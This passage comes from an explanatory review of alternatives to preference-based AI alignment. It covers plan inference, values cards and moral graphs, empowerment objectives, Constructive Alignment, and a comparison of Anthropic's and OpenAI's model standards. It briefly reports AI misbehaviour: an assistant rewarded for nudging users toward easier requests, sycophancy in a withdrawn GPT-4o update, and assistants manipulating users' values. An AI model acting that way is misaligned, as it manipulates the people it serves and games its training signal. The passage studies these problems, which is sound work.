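A plan shows what the care worker is trying to do but not why she prefers one letter to another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling such choices in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several standards. She then weighs these standards against each other where she can, a step the researchers call commensuration. Finally, she decides using the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

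Suppose she judges three drafts for honesty and kindness on a ten-point scale.

| Draft | Honesty | Kindness | Total if kindness counts double | Total if honesty counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 15 | 21 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 20 | 19 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 17 | 16 |

If the letter is going to the manager who trained her, she may count kindness double and choose B. If it is going to the owners, who have ignored complaints about staffing, she may count honesty double and choose A. Her preference between the drafts reverses even though her standards stay the same.

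She may also be unable to weigh honesty against kindness at all. She still ranks B above C, because B is better by both standards, but she cannot rank A against B. An assistant that used this model could drop C and show her the other two. A single utility function would have to rank A and B or give them equal values.

Philosophers call words like "honest" and "kind" thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can't always reduce these concepts to simple features of the text. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, it has to estimate what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action brought them closer to it.

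Learning someone's standards should help an assistant predict how she will judge new kinds of options, but it requires more information than learning a ranking. If she picks B over A and the assistant has the scores right, her weight on kindness must be more than three-quarters of her weight on honesty. If the assistant doesn't know the scores either, it learns very little from her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not be enough and suggest using language models' approximate grasp of evaluative words. They offer the three stages as a description of people, not a design for AI systems, and don't claim that anyone goes through all three for every decision.

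### Thick models of value

A developer could also ask people directly what they value. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that this requires "thick models of value", structured representations that restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They think preferences contain too little information, since someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

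They also criticise developers who simply write values down as text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant told to "be helpful" could give the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

Their main case study is a method from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024). The paper defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. For example, someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend wants it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy reflects something she values.

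To find such criteria, a chatbot interviews people about meaningful choices they have made and asks what they paid attention to. It leaves out whatever mattered only as a means to something else and puts the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. This can reveal differences between people who use the same word for what they value. One person who values honesty may watch for the limits of her evidence, while another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand her.

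The method can also uncover the values behind slogans. One question was how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. According to Edelman and colleagues, people who initially favoured a reply like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out to care about things such as whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser for a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph.

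Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. These figures show that people liked the process, but not that an assistant guided by the cards would serve anyone better, because the researchers left training a model to future work. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described thick models as mostly theoretical, and listed as an open question whether values collected this way can reliably guide an assistant.

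Some evidence suggests that values can be specific enough to guide choices. In a check for *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), participants learned what a user wanted to do and which of two values she put first, then predicted which of two options she would pick. They gave the expected answer in 182 of 200 trials (91%). Since the instructions told them to go by the user's values, this shows that people can recognise a value in an option, but not that users choose by their values.

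Smart and colleagues use "thick" in another sense, for descriptions that place values in the social setting where people live by them. They classified only 3% of their 94 papers as thick. But their raters agreed on this question 53% of the time, so the figure is uncertain and the category is hard to apply.

### What these models still assume

Each of these models avoids the settled-preference assumption, at least in part, but keeps some version of the others.

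| Model | Settled preference | Self-knowledge | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan inference | Drops it; the user needs only a goal | Drops the need to report the goal, but assumes she acts on it fairly sensibly | Keeps it |
| Evaluate, weigh, decide | Drops it; some options may stay unranked | Drops it for preferences, but keeps it for reasons if the system learns them from what she says | Keeps it for her standards, though her preferences may change with context |
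| Values cards | Drops it for preferences, but assumes she has values to find | Keeps a weaker form; she can recognise her values with help | Keeps it |

All of these approaches still rely on the authorisation assumption if an assistant acts on what it has inferred. Being 85% sure that the care worker is resigning, or having her values card, does not give an assistant permission to send her letter.

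Intentions can also be half-formed. After a bad shift, she might type "I'm done with this place" without having decided anything. A system that considers only whether she intends to resign or ask for a raise will miss this. It would do better to also consider that she may not have decided and, if that seems likely, to ask what happened on the shift.

An assistant can also induce the intention it infers. If it answers her complaint with a finished resignation letter and a button to send it, she may decide to resign partly because the letter is there. Similarly, someone who would have made pesto may choose red sauce because the robot mentioned only red and white. What she does next will seem to confirm that she wanted red sauce all along.

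Edelman and colleagues warn that in long dialogues it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The same problem applies to values cards, because a chatbot asks the questions and writes the card. Participants said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they may have adopted the chatbot's wording as their own. Researchers could test this by having two differently designed chatbots interview the same person and checking whether the cards match.

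People may not know their values any better than they know their preferences. The 2025 review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* concludes that values, goals and preferences are all hard to express. It found no research that explicitly tried to make them easier to express, though Klingefjord and colleagues' interviews seem to be such an attempt.

Reasons raise a similar problem, since people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, as in the stocking experiment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a reason can justify an action even if it didn't cause it. This is a good reply when a person wants help acting as she thinks she should. If the care worker says she wants to be kind to her manager, the assistant can write a kind letter, even if her motive is fear of a bad reference. The reply is weaker when the assistant has to predict what someone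 will enjoy.

### The case for preferences

Intentions, reasons and values are harder to test than preferences. A developer can set aside some of a user's choices, predict them, and count the correct predictions. She can ask a user whether a values card seems accurate, but the answer measures the user's approval of the card rather than its accuracy. Choices are also easy to collect, and as Gabriel notes, they let a system respond in real time.

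A reward function is also compact. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible outcomes would be enormous and still give little guidance in a new situation, whereas a few weights on cost, comfort and travel time can rank journeys nobody has taken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a strength that any replacement should keep.

They also accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people usually know how to weigh the considerations. A developer doesn't need a theory of a user's values to learn that the user will pay 20 dollars more to avoid changing trains. Preferences can also contribute to the other models. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about values, but not as a substitute for values.

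This defence depends on keeping the task narrow, because a score learned in one context may not carry over to another. If the care worker has approved twenty short, plain letters, her assistant can reasonably make this one short and plain. But it can't infer from those approvals whether she should give up the bonus to leave sooner.

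## Standards for an assistant that do not rest on predicted preferences

A temp on her first day in an office knows nothing about her manager's preferences. She still knows not to read his private letters, make promises in his name or claim to have finished a job she hasn't started, because these rules come from her role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI assistants should work similarly. An assistant would still learn what each user prefers, but a standard for good assistance would govern how it uses that knowledge.

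### The argument against preferentism

They call the view they reject preferentism and divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
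4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Someone can accept one thesis without the others. A developer might think the first is bad psychology and still build an assistant according to the third. The argument against the third and fourth can be set out like this:

1. People construct preferences from their values, reasons and social norms.
2. Preferences can therefore be incomplete, change or conflict, and then an assistant has no single ranking to satisfy.
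3. Preferences alone can't settle what the assistant should do in these cases, so it needs another standard.
4. The role of an assistant provides one.
5. Assistants also affect people other than their users, so everyone affected should have a say in the standard.

The evidence for the first premise is good for important, unfamiliar choices and weaker for habits such as taking milk in coffee.

A defender of the second thesis could object to the second premise by arguing that incomplete preferences are irrational, so an assistant should help people complete them. Suppose the woman who can't rank her two job offers holds the first and swaps it for the second. She then swaps the second for the first at 500 dollars less a year, because she can't rank those two either. She has lost 500 dollars a year through two trades that each seemed acceptable. But she can avoid this by never accepting an option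 that is worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen to show that such rules protect people with incomplete preferences. She therefore doesn't need a complete ranking, and her assistant has no reason to push her towards one.

The third premise relies on a limit of expected utility theory, which describes how to pursue preferences but not which ones are worth pursuing. The cases of Bob and Diana, whose preferences had identical scores, also support the premise.

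The fourth premise is harder to defend. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants and doesn't pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It respects the user's values, which may take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulation. It also refuses to harm others. These suggestions rule out many responses, but they don't fully determine what to do for the care worker who wants to resign on Friday. A secretary might help her by typing the letter, a union representative would help by checking her notice period, and a friend would help by asking what had happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they have no definitive standard and that society will have to choose one.

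Supporters of the proposal also point out that developers already follow part of it. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about a standard. A developer who accepts the proposal could therefore keep her reward model, but she would have to ask annotators clearer questions and stop describing the score as what users want.

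Turning a standard into a score can also reward an assistant for persuading users to ask for easier things. If an assistant averages 9 points on easy requests and 5 on hard ones, and training rewards its total over many requests, it scores higher when more of those requests are easy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests and have no preference between sequences, but they say nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

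Their case for the fifth premise includes an example about copyright. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories, most may say yes. Adding up these answers leaves out the people who wrote the stories, who might reasonably have a veto.

### Does agreement bring the old assumptions back?

Basing a standard on people's agreement seems to require the same self-knowledge and consent that preference learning assumes. People have to know what they want from an assistant and accept the rules freely, and these conditions may not hold if they often don't know what they want and often click through terms without reading them.

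One reply is that people know more about standards than about particular outputs. The widower can't describe the right tone for his wife's eulogy, but he knows he doesn't want the assistant to invent a story about her. This reply works for rules against lying and theft, but less well for questions such as how firmly an assistant should remind a woman of her health when she orders a burger. Many people have no settled view on that, and their answers may depend on how they are asked. After years of using flattering assistants, they may also come to see flattery as normal.

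Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't agreed on norms, developers could use the norms those people would agree to. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a similar idea in political theory, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Working out what people would agree to also requires predicting what they want, so the standard still depends on predicted preferences.

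Their better reply draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a standard should be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. A user has good reason to reject an assistant that deceives her, even if she has never thought about it. On this view, the justification matters more than her consent. But somebody still has to judge which objections are reasonable, and a company that profits from long conversations isn't a neutral judge of objections to them.

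Some rules do not need general agreement. If one user wants a blunt assistant and another a gentle one, each can have what they want with little harm to anyone else. Agreement matters most when an assistant's behaviour harms other people.

### Helping by keeping options open

Another way to help someone without predicting her preferences is to give her more control over what happens next. Researchers measure this control as empowerment. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version that they call effective empowerment. At each moment it is the mutual information between a person's action a and a later state of the world s⁺, given the present state s:

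I(a; s⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

It measures how much an observer learns about the future by seeing what the user does now. The assistant maximises the sum of this quantity over time, giving less weight to later moments.

Suppose a woman in a wheelchair can turn left to the kitchen or right to the garden, and does each half the time. If boxes block the way to the garden, she ends up in the kitchen whatever she tries, and her empowerment is zero. If a robot moves the boxes, her turn fully determines where she ends up, and her empowerment is 1 bit. If the robot then pushes her chair instead of letting her steer, and takes her to the wrong place one time in ten, her empowerment falls to 0.53 bits. A robot trained to increase her empowerment can therefore learn to clear the path and let her steer, without knowing where she wants to go.

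The measure depends on how she behaves. If she turns right nine times in ten, a clear path is worth only 0.47 bits. Oddly, if she always turns right, the robot gains nothing by moving the boxes in this one-step example, because an observer learns nothing from seeing her turn right.

Myers and colleagues avoid this in their theory by considering many possible goals at once. They prove that for a sufficiently long horizon

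√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.72 and β is the reliability of a noisily rational person. High empowerment therefore guarantees her some reward on average. The proof assumes that she could want any state of the world as much as any other, and that she can eventually reach all of them. The guarantee therefore depends on a model of what she wants, even though the method itself doesn't use one. The guarantee is also an average over goals, so it may not hold for a woman who only ever wants the garden.

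To estimate empowerment, the researchers trained one model to predict future states from the person's action and another to predict them without it. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which measures how much the person's action affected those states. The researchers tested this method in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, with a program that imitated human players in the human's role.

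| Kitchen | Assistant that empowers | Assistant that infers a reward | Assistant that acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

In one of the game's kitchens, the assistant learned to wait until its partner had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The results show that empowerment can work in a game. They are weaker evidence against inferring rewards, because the version of that method tested did no better than random play.

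### Empowerment in a language model

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to an assistant that completes computer code. When a programmer writes something predictable, what she types has little influence on how the program turns out, so the assistant should write that part and stop where she has a real decision to make.

The method finds these points by using a language model to calculate how likely each continuation of existing code is. It trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, and all four have 0.28. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

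One of the trained assistants helped a simulated programmer solve more than twice the share of problems that the strongest alternative did. In a double-blind study, 18 people then used this assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, short suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
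| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share that people accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People preferred the first assistant even though it wrote less for them. They each accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the second. They may have preferred it partly because its suggestions were shorter and less frequent. Comparing it with an untrained assistant that interrupted equally rarely would test this. The threshold was also much lower in this study than in the simulation, at about 6% instead of 80%, so the assistant learned to continue well past the point where the next words were nearly certain. The researchers still had to ask people what they preferred to find out whether the method had helped.

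Ellis and colleagues tested their method only on competitive programming problems. They expect it to work for other writing too, but predictable words can contain important decisions. For example, a language model might assign a high probability to "two weeks' notice" in a care worker's resignation letter, even though her contract requires four weeks and the date is hers to choose.

### When more options don't help

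People often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. The man who asked his assistant to refuse distractions until April was also deliberately reducing his options. An assistant that only maximised empowerment would have a reason to refuse his request, and to keep the woman with two job offers from accepting either one.

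Giving one person more options may also reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that repeatedly books scarce meeting rooms for a manager. Her colleagues may still get a room when she cancels, but their own actions now have little effect on whether they get one.

They measure a bystander's loss by comparing his empowerment under the trained assistant with his empowerment under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They prove that he loses overall if the harm from actions that help the user at his expense exceeds the most he could gain elsewhere. For example, if the trained assistant takes ten more such actions than the reference would, each reducing his empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, and he can gain at most 1.5 bits in other ways, he is worse off.

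In randomly generated grid worlds, such a loss occurred in 27% to 96% of environments, depending on the conditions. The definition counts any loss, however small, so these figures don't measure how much bystanders lost. The assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. A developer could add the bystander's empowerment to the objective, but would then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the user's.

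### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran argue that an assistant will influence its users' preferences whatever it does, so developers should govern the course of that influence. They call this approach Constructive Alignment. Like the models of Carroll and colleagues, it treats a person's preferences as changing over time, but it adds two distinctions. It separates her beliefs, b, from her preferences, θ, so learning that a sauce contains peanuts no longer counts in itself as a change of taste. It also separates what the assistant does from how its designers present options and collect feedback.

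The system tries to improve its estimate of the user's wellbeing over a whole course of events, τ, but only in ways that satisfy five criteria.

| Criterion | What it limits | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction when she looks back with her final preferences | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl |
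| Bounded influence | How far her preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy | Σ Δ_θ(t) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences | Expected error(b_(t+1)) ≤ error(b_t) |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options when the system is unsure what she wants | No formula |

The case of the woman whose assistant soothed her worries shows why one criterion isn't enough. She is content looking back, so the soothing passes the test of reflective endorsement, but it fails the test of epistemic integrity if it made her beliefs about her health less accurate. Epistemic integrity permits the assistant to correct the woman who wants to stop her blood-pressure tablets, but doesn't require it to, because its silence wouldn't make her mistake worse.

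The formula for bounded influence has some unwelcome effects. It adds up the shift in a user's preferences every week, so if a cookery course moves her tastes by 1 point in the first week and they stay there, the sum after ten weeks is 10, although her tastes changed only once. Lasting education could therefore use up the budget B faster than manipulation whose effects soon wear off. The formula also compares average preferences. If an assistant were equally likely to push a user to either political extreme, her average position wouldn't move, and the formula would give an influence of zero.

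Different formulas could fix these problems, but they wouldn't settle who chooses the limits. Kanwal and Tran leave open the tolerances, the baseline and the method of measuring preferences, and describe all three as choices that involve values. They suggest that the right baseline for a teaching system may be a human tutor instead of no intervention. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where the person is already on a harmful course.

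If the developer sets the limits, a company that earns more from attached users decides how much attachment is acceptable. If the user sets them, the assistant may later change her view of where they should be. A regulator could set outer limits and let users choose stricter ones before they start. But preferences and beliefs can't be observed directly, so the regulator would have to check compliance using estimates, possibly from the system it was checking. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments, and nobody has shown that a developer could enforce all five criteria at once.

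### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have also written their own standards. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since 2024. The comparison below uses that constitution and the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate wishes | Read a request neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow the user's instructions, including what they imply, within limits set by OpenAI and the developer of the product |
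| Deeper goals | Consider the aim behind the request, for example by pointing out other bugs while fixing one | Raise a concern if the user's plan doesn't fit her broader goals |
| Autonomy | Respect her right to decide matters within her own life | Respect her final decision after raising the concern |
| Wellbeing | Give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Follow specific protective rules, for example on self-harm, and pursue no goals beyond the instructions and the Spec |
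| Reliance | Accept reliance that she would endorse on reflection | Support her ties to other people and don't encourage isolation or emotional reliance |

Both companies want the assistant to voice any concerns and then usually comply. If the chess player asks for another puzzle at eleven, an assistant that followed either text would probably mention her bedtime and provide the puzzle. Anthropic adds that when a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her welfare.

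Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in how they handle conflicts. Anthropic mostly asks Claude to weigh the considerations and use its judgement. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, and some of its rules, including the one on ties to other people, override anything a developer or user asks. Neither company would let a business instruct the assistant to make a lonely man feel guilty for logging off. Anthropic forbids businesses to have Claude emotionally manipulate users against their own interests.

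Anthropic's test for reliance still relies on predicted preferences, because Claude has to estimate what a user would endorse on reflection. The man with severe dyslexia would probably endorse having an assistant write his letters. The estimate is harder for a woman who has confided in Claude every evening for a year, and her reliance may have shaped what she would endorse. Anthropic says Claude can give her emotional support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. This is sensible advice, and Claude can follow it even if its estimate is wrong.

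Neither document is a negotiated agreement of the kind that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 and changed parts of the Model Spec as a result, but the company decided which changes to make.

### Do models follow these standards?

A written rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI told its models not to be sycophantic in the February 2025 Model Spec, two months before it released the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw.

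*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and keeping social boundaries. The assistants showed low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on not trying to manipulate users' values. Language models simulated the users and judged the answers, and the assistants tested are now more than a year old.

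In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The models differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers found that strong disagreement often pointed to contradictions or gaps in the written standards, and these make it impossible to tell whether a model complied. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that any model broke a rule, because companies may want their models to behave differently.

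Both companies ask their assistants to volunteer information the user would want, and Cahyono's more recent experiment covers this one duty. A saved preference for short answers made both companies' models leave out critical items more often, though they still did better than the other three models tested.

Customers may be trusting the written standards without such tests. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because of the company's claims about its constitutional method, which nobody had independently evaluated. Testing the rules on reliance would take longer than testing a single answer, because researchers would have to follow users for months. They would also have to compare those users with people who used a different assistant or none, since users' approval at the end could be a result of their reliance.
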